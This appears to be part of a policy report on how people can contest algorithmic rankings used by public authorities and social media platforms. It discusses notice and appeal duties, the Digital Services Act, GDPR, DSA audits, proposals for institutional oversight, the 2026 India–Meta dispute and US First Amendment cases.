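When a public body decides against someone, it usually has to tell the person, give reasons, listen to objections and allow an independent review. In the United States, the laws behind many federal programmes specify procedures for notice and a hearing, according to Lawfare. These duties work well for a decision such as refusing a disability payment, which has a date, a recipient and a responsible official. They work badly if the authority applies them to every position in a ranked list, but most have a workable equivalent for rankings.

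| Duty | Problem if it covers every position | What it could cover instead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Positions change with each vote or page load, so authors would receive endless messages | A spam label, a change of category, a merger with another proposal, or a final place below a cut-off |
| Reasons | A full explanation could involve thousands of predictions | The ranking rule and the facts recorded about the item |
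| Hearing | Every author could argue for a better place | A disputed fact, with a hearing also for anyone who would lose a place |
| Independent review | The reviewer has no standard for the "right" position | Whether staff and software followed the published rule |

Notice comes first because people cannot use a procedure they don't know about. *Designing for Contestation* cites Myers West's survey of social media users, in which 245 respondents chose not to appeal against moderation. Some said they did not know how or did not expect a reply.

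A ranking position becomes much more like an ordinary decision when someone acts on it. Suppose the city's voting lasts 30 days and only the 20 most supported proposals go forward for costing. The ramp is listed under the wrong district for the first ten days and gains no supporters. After the resident finds someone to correct the error, it gains seven a day for the remaining 20 days and finishes with 140, while the proposal in twentieth place has 165. At that rate for all 30 days, the ramp would have had 210.

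The city could reasonably treat the result at the cut-off as a decision, with notice, reasons and a chance to object. But correcting the district after voting closes changes nothing, so a useful remedy must restore the lost exposure, for example through ten more days of voting. One reason to prefer extra voting time to adding 70 supporters is that the ramp might not have gained seven a day in the first ten days. The city could also estimate the cost of 21 proposals instead of 20, so that nobody who relied on the published result would lose a place.

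The reading queue has a hidden cut-off, the point at which the duty officer stops reading. During a flood, the agency couldn't send everyone below the cut-off a letter explaining why, but it could automatically notify them that no official had opened their messages and give them a number to call. A prompt notice would help someone stranded on a roof more than an independent review after the flood.

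### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act creates similar duties for private companies that run commercial feeds. Article 17 requires all services that host users' content to give reasons when they demote a post as illegal or contrary to their terms. They must state the facts behind the decision, the law or term they relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal.

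Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the platform's own system. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. Under Article 21, the author can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which cannot impose a binding settlement. Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17.

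The Act's rules on recommendations do more for readers than for authors. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to disclose the main parameters that explain why a user sees certain information, and to describe any options for changing them. Article 38 provides the option without profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A resident can choose that option for her own feed, but a volunteer group that posts river levels cannot choose it for the people it wants to reach.

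Under the Act, the volunteer group's rights depend on why its posts rank low. If a spam filter labels the posts and the platform demotes them under its terms, the group is entitled to reasons, and it can complain internally and take the dispute to an outside body. If the model instead gives the posts a low score because it predicts that few people will reply, the group has none of these rights, even though just as many residents might miss the river levels. The complaints procedure in Article 20 would not help, because it also concerns decisions about illegality or breach of terms.

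So the text has a gap, but it is uncertain how far the gap extends. An operator that pushes down posts it considers clickbait or "low quality", without banning them, could call this ordinary scoring. If its terms describe the kind of post it will push down, the author can reply that the operator has found her post incompatible with those terms, and she probably has the better argument. An operator that builds the same penalty into its model, without a label or a written policy, is harder to challenge.

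Article 53 also lets users complain to a national regulator that a platform has broken the Act. The group can use it to allege a breach of Article 27 if the platform's published account of its main parameters is false. The complaint could lead to an investigation of the rule that produced a post's position, though not to a review of that one position. The breach would be hard to prove, because outsiders can rarely compare the published parameters with the system in use.

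Even authors with a right of appeal may not know they have it, because a demotion without a statement of reasons looks just like a low score. X's label checker would help if X extended it beyond its pilot users.

### A city's own website

It is easy to assume that the same rules protect the resident who proposed the ramp. In most respects her city's website looks like an online platform. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) describe one as a service that stores information from users and, at their request, disseminates it to the public. Recital 14 adds that registration does not matter if the site admits people automatically. A site on which any resident can post a proposal for everyone to read easily fits this description. (The reading queue does not, because it shows messages only to staff.)

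But recital 5 limits the Act to services "normally provided for remuneration", and residents pay nothing to post. This alone does not exclude a city's participation platform, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Papasavvas* (2014) that the money can come from someone other than the user, such as an advertiser. In *Humbel* (1988), however, the court held that state schooling is not a service provided for remuneration, because the state funds it with public money and does not seek a profit. A participation platform funded by taxes is much more like state schooling than a website funded by advertising.

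One could argue that "normally" refers to the type of service, and that companies normally run online platforms for money. A city may also pay a company to host its website, and that company is clearly providing a paid service. But under recital 13, hosting services that act only as infrastructure for a platform do not themselves disseminate its content to the public. The company might therefore owe some duties as a host while the city, which chose the sort order, owed none.

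The Act probably does not cover an unpaid platform that a city runs itself. The resident may then have a clearer right to reasons when X demotes her post than when city hall hides her proposal. National administrative law may give her a remedy against the city, but she would usually have to show that the city made a decision.

### When a ranking counts as a decision about a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

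Public authorities will more often rely on a law that authorises the decision. The express right to contest in Article 22(3) does not cover these cases. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so the affected person has to look there for a right to challenge.

In most public uses, a person is involved between the software's ranking and the outcome. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 makes it less certain that this involvement prevents a decision from being based "solely" on automation. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

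The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it made no decision and the lender could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

SCHUFA concerned credit, so applying it to rankings takes further argument. It would apply only if the ranking used personal data about an identifiable person, software alone produced the score or position, someone drew strongly on it, and the result significantly affected the person whose data was used. Public authorities' rankings meet these conditions to very different degrees.

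The emergency reading queue is the closest parallel to the credit score. Software may give a stranded woman's message such a low urgency score that the officer stops reading before he reaches it, and nobody sends a boat. He was free to read further, just as the lender was free to ignore the credit score. But if he relied on the order to decide whom to help, it would be strange to say that the score had no effect on his decision. A response to a consultation on parking charges could rank just as low without any comparable effect on its author.

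The ramp is a weaker case because its position comes from votes on an idea, not an assessment of the resident, although she may suffer if the city doesn't build it. On a commercial feed, the county has no claim because the Regulation protects only natural persons. An individual author whose living depends on reaching an audience might meet the test, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court accepted that X's restriction of one user's account met it. Most authors whose posts get few views would struggle to show a significant effect.

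### Remedies in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires states that join to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems lead to human rights violations. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, affected people must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that it made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

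"Substantially informed" is a much easier test to meet than "solely automated". An officer who reads messages in an order set by software is making decisions that the software has substantially informed, even if he occasionally skips down the list. The right to contest the use of the system would also have helped the victims of robo-debt, who won individual cases without stopping the system.

The difficulty is showing that human rights are at stake. A missed rescue call could involve the right to life, and systematic suppression of one group's posts could involve freedom of expression or discrimination, but ranking a playground proposal thirtieth involves none of these. The convention, like the AI Act, also defines AI systems as ones that infer how to produce outputs from their inputs, so both definitions probably exclude sorting by votes.

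The convention covers public authorities and private bodies acting on their behalf. States must also address risks from other private companies, but they have more choice about how. The convention is therefore more useful to a resident challenging a city or its supplier than to one challenging a commercial feed where the city only posts. It binds only states that ratify it, and a resident would normally rely on the national law that puts it into effect.

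### Nobody has a right to first place

The obvious objection is that a ranking always disappoints someone. If 60 people submit proposals and only 20 proposals can go forward, 40 will lose however good the procedure is. Nobody has a right to a high position, so there might seem to be nothing to appeal against.

A job applicant has no right to the job either, but she can still complain if the employer mixed up her certificate with someone else's. Likewise, the resident can challenge the facts behind her proposal's position without claiming that the ramp deserves to come first. The remedy is to correct the district and restore the lost voting time, which is all she is entitled to, even if the ramp then finishes thirtieth.

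People can also complain that a ranking treated them unequally. If the city merges one resident's proposal with a similar one but leaves a councillor's duplicate on the page, a reviewer can compare the two cases. Prediction models make such comparisons harder. A post in Somali may score low with most viewers because they don't read Somali, which does not show that the model is unfair. It would be more suspicious if Somali readers saw these posts less often than similar posts in the majority language. A reviewer would need viewing data from many posts to find out, so this kind of complaint suits a group better than a single author.

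A challenge can also allege that the authority didn't follow its own rule. If a city promises a random order but its page keeps showing the oldest proposals first, people can see the error without judging which proposals are good.

Limiting challenges to grounds like these makes them manageable, but it shuts out some people with a serious complaint. A resident's proposal may lose because she submitted it in the last week and it appeared at the bottom of a page sorted by support. If the city filed it correctly and followed its own rule, she can't win an appeal, because her objection is to the rule itself. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) make a related criticism of automated speech moderation, which they say applies a single trade-off and gives society too little room to argue about it. A hearing about one post's position doesn't provide that room either, because the reviewer can't decide how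 much a reply should be worth or whether early proposals should have an advantage.

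## The case for governing the ranking rule instead of single results

A ranking rule sets how much a reply counts and whether early proposals have an advantage. People who want public control of the rule think the public should make these choices, mainly because a ranking makes too many small allocations for anyone to correct one at a time. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) covers 19 uses of participation platforms, with a median of 628 proposals and a maximum of 18,859. If a city re-sorts 628 proposals once a day for 30 days, the software assigns 18,840 places. Staff could check a few dozen of them, and most residents whose proposals dropped would never find out, whereas a council could debate the rule behind all of them in an evening.

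Changing the rule can also help people who lost out even though the ranking contained no error. A different sort order would help the resident who proposed a bus shelter in the last week, and everyone else who made a late proposal. Supporters therefore want the public to approve the rule before an authority uses it, and an independent reviewer to check its effects afterwards.

### Why a human check can make matters worse

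The best-known argument for this shift is in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings about such oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

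Green argues, based on experiments and records of real overrides, that people are mostly bad at overseeing software. He also argues that a promise of human oversight makes flawed software look acceptable. Once a policy says that a person will check the results, the agency faces less pressure to justify using the software at all, and it can blame that person if something goes wrong.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over sentences. The court upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may never change one.

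A county could defend a reading queue the same way. It could buy a model that gives low urgency scores to messages in Somali, then tell critics that the duty officer is free to scroll down. Green would tell the county to fix the model or stop using it. That is sound advice for a queue, but it fits a commercial feed less well, because the county can't fix X's formula and nobody can sort a million feeds a day by hand. Some of what matters in a flood, such as which road is under water tonight, is also hard to write into a formula in advance.

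### Green's procedure, step by step

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. In the first, the agency must justify the software in writing. It starts by asking whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the software was, as campaigners say of police facial recognition. If the use is permissible, the agency weighs how much the decision needs human discretion against how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if its workings are open to inspection and rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

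The two scales give four starting points. The ranking examples in this table are additions to Green's scheme.

| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness | Green's starting point | Ranking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Mostly or only software | Sorting notices by date |
| Low | Low | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Filing proposals by district with an untested tool |
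| High | High | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Ordering pleas for rescue with a well-tested model |
| High | Low | Only people | Ordering pleas for rescue with an untested model |

If people and software will work together, the agency must then show that they can do so. Researchers first watch laypeople use the system in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with practitioners. The agency may adopt the software only if the results suggest that the software improves decisions and that staff can carry out the promised oversight. The agency also needs a plan to keep monitoring, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

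In the second stage the agency publishes its justification, and it may not use the software until the public or an elected body has approved. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before a city department there uses a surveillance technology, it must report on the planned uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public and votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests following the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

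The agency could test the reading queue by replaying 2,000 messages from a past flood, 40 of them pleas for rescue. An officer who read 150 messages in random order would find three pleas on average. Suppose the software puts 34 of the 40 among the first 150. That is a large improvement, but if five of the six it missed were in Somali, the council should learn this before it votes.

Green intends the procedure for high-stakes uses, so laboratory tests would be excessive for a noticeboard sorted by date. Cambridge's ordinance shows that a council can hold such a vote, but not that councillors spot bad software. The procedure also covers only systems that an agency adopts. A council could ask the county to justify relying on X for flood warnings, but X would not need the council's approval to change a ranking weight.

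### Choosing a sort for residents' proposals

A city has much more freedom on its own participation platform, but it still needs a reason to prefer one order to another. Janssens and Van De Putte offer a framework for finding that reason, starting with the purpose of the list. A city may sort proposals for residents to discuss online, for a committee to discuss in a meeting, or for people to vote on. Each purpose may need a different order.

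The sort can draw on three kinds of information. Content covers a proposal's text, planned location and estimated cost. Evaluation covers residents' approvals or "likes". Metadata covers a proposal's history on the site, such as its posting date and number of views.

Janssens and Van De Putte surveyed eight platforms and found that they ordered proposals in very different ways, with little explanation. Some showed the newest proposals first by default and others used a random order. Six let users choose another sort, and six offered sorting by number of approvals. The platforms also implemented random order differently. Parta reshuffles the list each time someone opens it. Go Vocal shows everyone the same random order and changes it once a day, so a proposal that happens to be first on the day of a newspaper article gets a large advantage.

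Janssens and Van De Putte make two arguments against sorting by approvals during online discussion. The first is that a count of approvals means little without the number of people who saw the proposal. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a proposal for a playground and 100 approved it, while 50 have seen one for a bus shelter and 25 approved it. The playground ranks higher, although its approval rate is 10% and the bus shelter's is 50%, and its high position brings it still more viewers. The second argument is that counts favour people who are comfortable online, who may be a majority on the website but a minority in the city.

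Their other argument applies even if everyone has seen every proposal. In their example, 100 users consider 30 proposals. A group of 45 approves one set of ten, a separate group of 35 approves another ten, and the remaining 20 approve the last ten. If the three sets are about cycling, playgrounds and disabled access, sorting by approvals fills the first ten places with cycling proposals, though most users approved none of them, and puts the first access proposal in place 21.

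Janssens and Van De Putte compare this with two alternatives. A proportional order gives each group places according to its size. An order with maximum coverage is designed to put something each user approves of near the top.

| Place | Most approvals | Proportional | Maximum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycling | Cycling | Cycling |
| 2 | Cycling | Playground | Playground |
| 3 | Cycling | Cycling | Access |
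| 4 | Cycling | Playground | Cycling |
| 5 | Cycling | Access | Playground |
| Users who approve something in the first three places | 45 | 80 | 100 |

A cyclist might object that maximum coverage gives a group of 20 as many of the first three places as a group of 45. Janssens and Van De Putte answer that group size should not matter during a discussion, because everyone needs to hear the minority's case before deciding. They think the list should reflect group sizes for a committee's agenda or a vote. A city that accepts both points would use one sort in the first month and another in the second, a choice that a council could make but a clerk handling an appeal could not.

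The argument rests mostly on principle. Janssens and Van De Putte say that nobody has run systematic experiments on sorting methods for these platforms, and they rely on studies of search engines, where most people look only at the first page. An audit of Consul's orderings gives more direct evidence. Real groups also overlap more than the three in the example, which would reduce the effect.

### When a setting works like a rule

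Cities often treat a default sort as a technical detail. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains how such details can make policy. His main example is eCAT, software that the US Social Security Administration requires its examiners to use when they first assess a disability claim. eCAT takes the examiner through a series of screens and compiles the official explanation that judges read if the claimant appeals, but it is not a ranking system.

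eCAT follows the five-step legal test for disability, but it also determines which options an examiner sees at each step. In one update, the agency configured eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a determination on a particular rule in the regulations, but did not amend the regulations themselves. Talbert argues that a line of reasoning missing from the screens will also be missing from the record, so a judge will have no reason to ask about it.

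He calls a second case analytically stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release as a possible recommendation in its software for assessing detainees, and one study estimated that this halved releases. Here, too, the agency changed a setting instead of proposing a new regulation.

A default sort resembles these settings because it affects every case before anyone opens one, and leaves little trace. The legal comparison is weaker because Talbert would require agencies to consider a public rulemaking procedure only if officials must use the system in decisions about legally protected interests, its design limits the reasoning the law allows, and that design shapes the record that courts review. A ranking of playground proposals would probably meet none of these conditions. A mandatory emergency queue might meet the first, but courts will rarely see the order in which an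 officer read messages. For most rankings, his essay therefore supports publishing the settings more strongly than it supports a legal duty to consult on them.

Updates need the same attention as the original choice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a test for when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies and so requires a new procedure. X's new weight for a reply was enough to reverse the order of the bridge notice and the rival claim. Under a good trigger, a comparable change to an agency's own queue would require a new procedure.

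### What regulators and auditors can examine on a commercial feed

The Digital Services Act gives the European public some indirect control over the ranking rules of the largest feeds. Article 34 requires the feeds' operators to assess systemic risks, including risks from the design of their ranking systems. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, group these risks into four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; democracy and public security; and health and the protection of minors. Article 35 requires operators to reduce the risks, if necessary by changing the ranking. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and approved researchers can request internal data.

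A regulator can use these duties to object to part of the ranking formula. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk that its feed draws people into long runs of similar videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, links this failure to Articles 34 and 35. The Commission thinks TikTok should stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want, according to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026). TikTok rejects the findings, in a reply quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms them, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

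Such a change would affect every viewer, far more people than any appeal could help. It might not help public authorities, because the local video in the flood example would still outrank the warning on likes and comments alone.

A risk assessment could examine flood warnings. Meßmer and Degeling recommend that auditors study the platform and decide whom to involve, write a specific scenario, choose ways to measure it, and evaluate the results. A scenario might be that residents near a river who don't follow the county see its warning only after the road has flooded. An auditor with access to the operator's data could measure the delay and test whether a different ranking formula shortens it.

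Actual audits have been less ambitious. For *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO tested whether X met its duties to disclose the main parameters of its ranking (Article 27) and to offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) from August 2024 to June 2025. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but only because it could not assess ten provisions that the Commission was already investigating. Otherwise the opinion would have been "positive with comments", which implies that neither ranking duty received a negative conclusion.

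The ten provisions included the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. BDO therefore examined what X tells users about the ranking but gave no opinion on whether X had properly assessed the ranking's effects on society. An auditor can confirm that X has disclosed a parameter without asking whether a reply should count 27 times as much as a like. The duty to disclose "main parameters" is also vague. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that TikTok takes the term to mean broad categories of signals, while X and YouTube do not define it.

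X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was willing to give negative opinions on matters under investigation, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then replaced the firm. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviewed the first round of audits across the industry and found that auditors were reluctant to test ranking systems or form opinions on them.

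Compact (2026) counts 19 negative opinions in the second round, which covered 23 services. One failed duty is enough to make an overall opinion negative, so the count can overstate how many services failed on ranking.

Operators' own assessments have the same weakness. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the November 2025 reports dealt with elections and public debate. Members of the public who want to check for themselves face documents that *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". It also describes a tool for searching them.

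Despite these shortcomings, operators may still be able to change their rules. Szymielewicz recounts in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that Facebook made 63 temporary emergency changes before the 2020 US election, including some that demoted posts likely to incite violence. Little is known about what these changes achieved. A public body that wanted to govern such changes would need to know their effects as well as what was changed.

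### What a public register adds

The Act's audits cover a few dozen well-known services. A resident is much less likely to know that software orders the messages her county receives. A public algorithm register addresses this by listing the automated systems a government uses, their purposes and the offices responsible. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The US federal government publishes a related inventory, which, according to Caputo, lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

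A register gives residents, journalists and councillors a starting point for questioning a ranking, though it can't show whether the ranking is fair. For the reading queue, a useful entry would list which messages the software sorts, what raises or lowers their scores, how many messages staff usually read, and who can change the settings. The register should also keep old versions of the entry, so that if a group of Somali speakers noticed in May that the county had stopped answering them, they could see that the supplier had updated the model in April.

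A register entry that says only "AI tool for social media monitoring" would be nearly useless. A register limited to AI would also probably leave out sorting by number of approvals, even though this can bury a fifth of the residents' proposals. For a participation platform, the city could put the same information on the page, next to the list of proposals.

### When a fair rule wrongs someone

A council may approve a sensible ranking rule, and an auditor may confirm that the software follows it, but a resident's proposal for a library ramp can still lose ten days of voting because the software recorded the wrong district. Even without an error, maximum coverage might rank the ramp below a more popular plan for lower kerbs, because the same group supports both and the kerb plan already represents that group near the top. This treats the group fairly but leaves the resident unable to get into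 the library.

Green acknowledges that public officials have to treat people equally, which favours fixed rules, but also respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. A better rule can reduce the number of hard cases, but its designers can't foresee them all.

Supporters of governing the rule can reply that individual complaints are evidence about the rule. Suppose 30 residents complain in a year that the software misfiled their proposals, and 24 of the proposals concern places within 100 metres of a district boundary. The city then has good reason to suspect that the software handles boundaries badly. It should also check a random sample of proposals, because complaints come disproportionately from people who know how to complain.

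Some complaints can target the rule directly. In *Bits of Freedom v Meta*, decided by an Amsterdam court in October 2025, a Dutch campaign group challenged how Facebook and Instagram offered feeds that don't use profiling. The group argued that the option was hard to find and that the apps kept switching back to the profiled feed (Fabbri, 2026, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*). It did not have to show that any particular post should have ranked higher.

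But complaints improve a rule only if someone with power over it has to read them together. The robo-debt appeals changed individual debts but not the system. A city could avoid this by sending its council a yearly summary of complaints and overrides and requiring the council to say what it will change. A better rule next year would come too late for the resident who proposed the ramp, so the city also has to be able to correct the district listed for her proposal while the vote is still open.

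## The case against government control over a platform's ranking

Opponents of an override think that government should have no special control over the order of posts on Facebook and X, because these platforms belong to private companies and residents use them to criticise the city as well as to hear from it. A city that corrects a proposal's district, by contrast, is fixing its own website.

Opponents worry that such a control works the same way whatever the post is about. If officials can raise a flood warning in the ranking, they can also raise a video of the mayor opening a bridge a week before an election. They can bury critics' posts too, without editing or removing them. If a resident usually reads 12 posts and officials have pinned 10, only two are left for everyone else, including a neighbour who thinks the bridge cost too much.

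People can oppose government control over ranking without thinking that platforms do their job well. Withrow and Weissmann point out that moderation software with 99.9% accuracy would make hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads, and they call human involvement essential. They object to laws that dictate the result, such as a California bill that would have let people sue a platform if its algorithm delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws. Critics said that platforms would protect themselves by also removing lawful posts, and the governor vetoed the bill. On this argument, a government can influence a feed without being able to pin posts itself, by making some of the company's mistakes much more expensive than others.

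### India's dispute with Meta

The 2026 dispute between India and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a recent example of such influence. On 23 July, Prime Minister Narendra Modi posted a video addressed to students protesting over leaked exam papers. It stayed up on Instagram, but Facebook briefly restricted its copy. Hindustan Times' *When PM Modi's reel briefly vanished* reports that the post disappeared and returned on the same day, while Jagran Josh's *Why Did Meta Remove PM Modi's Video?* (2026) puts the restriction between about 12:30 and 5 a.m. on 28 July.

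Either way, this was a removal rather than a low ranking, so the case is evidence about how a government gets a moderation error corrected, and only indirectly about how feeds order posts.

Meta apologised and blamed a "technical glitch". Open Magazine's *'Technical glitch' isn't enough* (2026) reports that on 28 July S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's IT ministry, called this explanation "not acceptable in its entirety". He wanted assurances that software would not take down posts from the verified accounts of prominent people. A day later, according to The New Indian Express' *PM Modi Facebook post removal* (2026), Meta told the ministry that it would give such accounts extra oversight and several layers of review.

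Meta's explanations varied. Khaleej Times' *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post* (2026) reports that the company called the cause an "operational error", while Financial Express' *Meta apologises to IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that it blamed automated content filters. Both could be true, but neither explains why the filters picked this post. The only specific account comes from an unnamed person who attended a later meeting with the IT minister. Aryan's *Meta apologises to Vaishnaw over erroneous takedown of PM Modi's post* quotes this person's account that a sudden surge of visitors had led Meta's software to flag the video as a deepfake. If that is right, it should concern emergency agencies, whose warnings also need to spread quickly.

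On 5 August a parliamentary committee demanded an apology from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to Financial Express, the committee's letter gave him three days to apologise or risk losing safe harbour, a platform's legal immunity from liability for what its users post. The same day Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, met the minister in Delhi and apologised in a public statement. Unnamed government sources said Zuckerberg had apologised too, but Aryan could not verify this.

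Unnamed officials are also the source for the demand for human review. They told Business Standard (*Need a human touch*, 2026) that the ministry had asked Meta not to let software take down posts by itself. One official said Facebook's software had removed a government department's post about the extradition of fugitives who support Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state, because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan".

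After the August meeting and again in September, unnamed government sources argued that Meta's ranking disqualifies it from immunity altogether. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects a company only if, among other conditions, it does not "select the receiver" of what it transmits. A ranked feed arguably selects the receiver every time someone opens it.

Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* (2026) sets out weaknesses in the argument. India's rules already allow for large platforms promoting content for money and require them to label it, so it is hard to argue that targeting is incompatible with immunity. Courts also decide case by case whether a company meets the conditions for immunity, and no ministry can withdraw it by announcement. An expert cited in Mint's *Can India revoke Meta's safe harbour protection?* adds that a platform loses immunity only for particular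 content. Even if the threat was legally unsound, it could still worry Meta, because India is its largest market and the company could not be sure how a court would rule.

### Who can correct a platform through political pressure

Political pressure may not have got the video restored. On either date, it was back before Krishnan's criticism appeared on the afternoon of 28 July, although Jagran Josh credits an earlier outcry. The government clearly did obtain an apology in person within 13 days and a promise of special care for prominent accounts.

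Meta already gave such accounts special care through its "cross-check" programme, which sends posts by politicians, ministries and other prominent users to human reviewers, while ordinary users' posts go through an automated process. Hindustan Times reports that the list once covered 5.8 million accounts. Modi was probably on it, in which case the reviewers either never saw his video or failed to prevent the mistake. A county press officer may not be on the list, and she can't summon Meta's executives to explain if a filter removes her flood warning.

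Ordinary users in India have had a harder time, partly because of the government's own rules. Since February, platforms have had three hours instead of 36 to remove content that an authority declares unlawful. (Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) gives the new limit as two hours.) The largest platforms must also use automated tools to find and block identical copies. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi's automated takedown law*. Meta attributes the increase to the blocking of copies rather than to more orders.

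The rule requires "appropriate human oversight". *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) argues that the rule's design makes human judgement impossible, which is probably too strong. The total works out at about 30,000 items a day, and Meta could afford the roughly 60 full-time reviewers needed to spend one minute on each. The greater problem is that Meta risks its immunity if it leaves up something unlawful, but risks much less if it blocks something lawful, such as a birthday greeting.

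The youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, filed a petition in the Delhi High Court on 25 November. It alleges that Meta's system blocked lawful posts, including birthday greetings, that had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, in common. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January. The allegations remain unproven. Meta's notices to the party mention an automated system and "legal requirements" but no particular order, so the party can't tell whether an official, a matching error or Meta's own policy was responsible.

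News outlets had similar trouble during protests in October. *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters* (Ali, 2026) describes an Instagram video of police trying to detain a woman who was clinging to a pole. The video had more than 10 million views when Instagram restricted it.

Courts helped some users. On 5 October the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed the notice that had led to the blocking of a news company's Facebook page, because the officer who issued it was too junior. The court also held that affected users must get a copy of such notices. On 30 November the ministry asked platforms to tell users who had ordered a restriction and under what law, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). These steps benefited affected users generally, but the news company waited more than six weeks for its ruling, while Modi's video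 was restored within hours.

The dispute came closest to ranking in October, when the ministry sent Meta two advisories. Sinha reports that they asked for "enhanced diligence" over algorithmic recommendations during sensitive periods, and for feeds that do not push users toward "a single or limited set of narratives". Officials sent these requests to one company while people were protesting against the authorities, and Sinha finds no clear legal basis for them, although a regulator worried about manipulation might ask for the same thing. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta changed its ranking in response, which is a reason to distrust this way of governing a feed.

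### Is a ranking protected speech?

In the United States, a law that let officials pin posts on a private company's feed would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Much would depend on whether a company's ranking of other people's posts counts as its own speech.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reviewed challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, much as an editor does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It did not decide whether a feed is also expression if it responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. Justice Barrett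 wrote separately that companies may be expressing their views through some algorithms but not others.

*Meta v. Bonta* concerns the open question of whether personalised ranking is a platform's own expression. California's SB 976 restricts personalised, "addictive" feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Meta, Google and TikTok argued that the law interferes with their expression. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block it while the case continues. He compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (quoted in a law-firm alert on Mondaq, 2026). On this reasoning, the posts are the users' speech and the ranking adds no message from the company.

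An ordinary ranking formula only partly reflects the viewer. Its predictions are about the viewer, but the company chooses how much weight each one gets. When X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, the order of posts could change even if no viewer's interests had changed. A court could reasonably see that choice either as expressing an idea or as merely tuning a product.

Law professors supporting the companies on appeal take the broader view that the First Amendment protects decisions about which messages belong together, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) that the law also violates teenagers' rights by keeping recommended posts from them.

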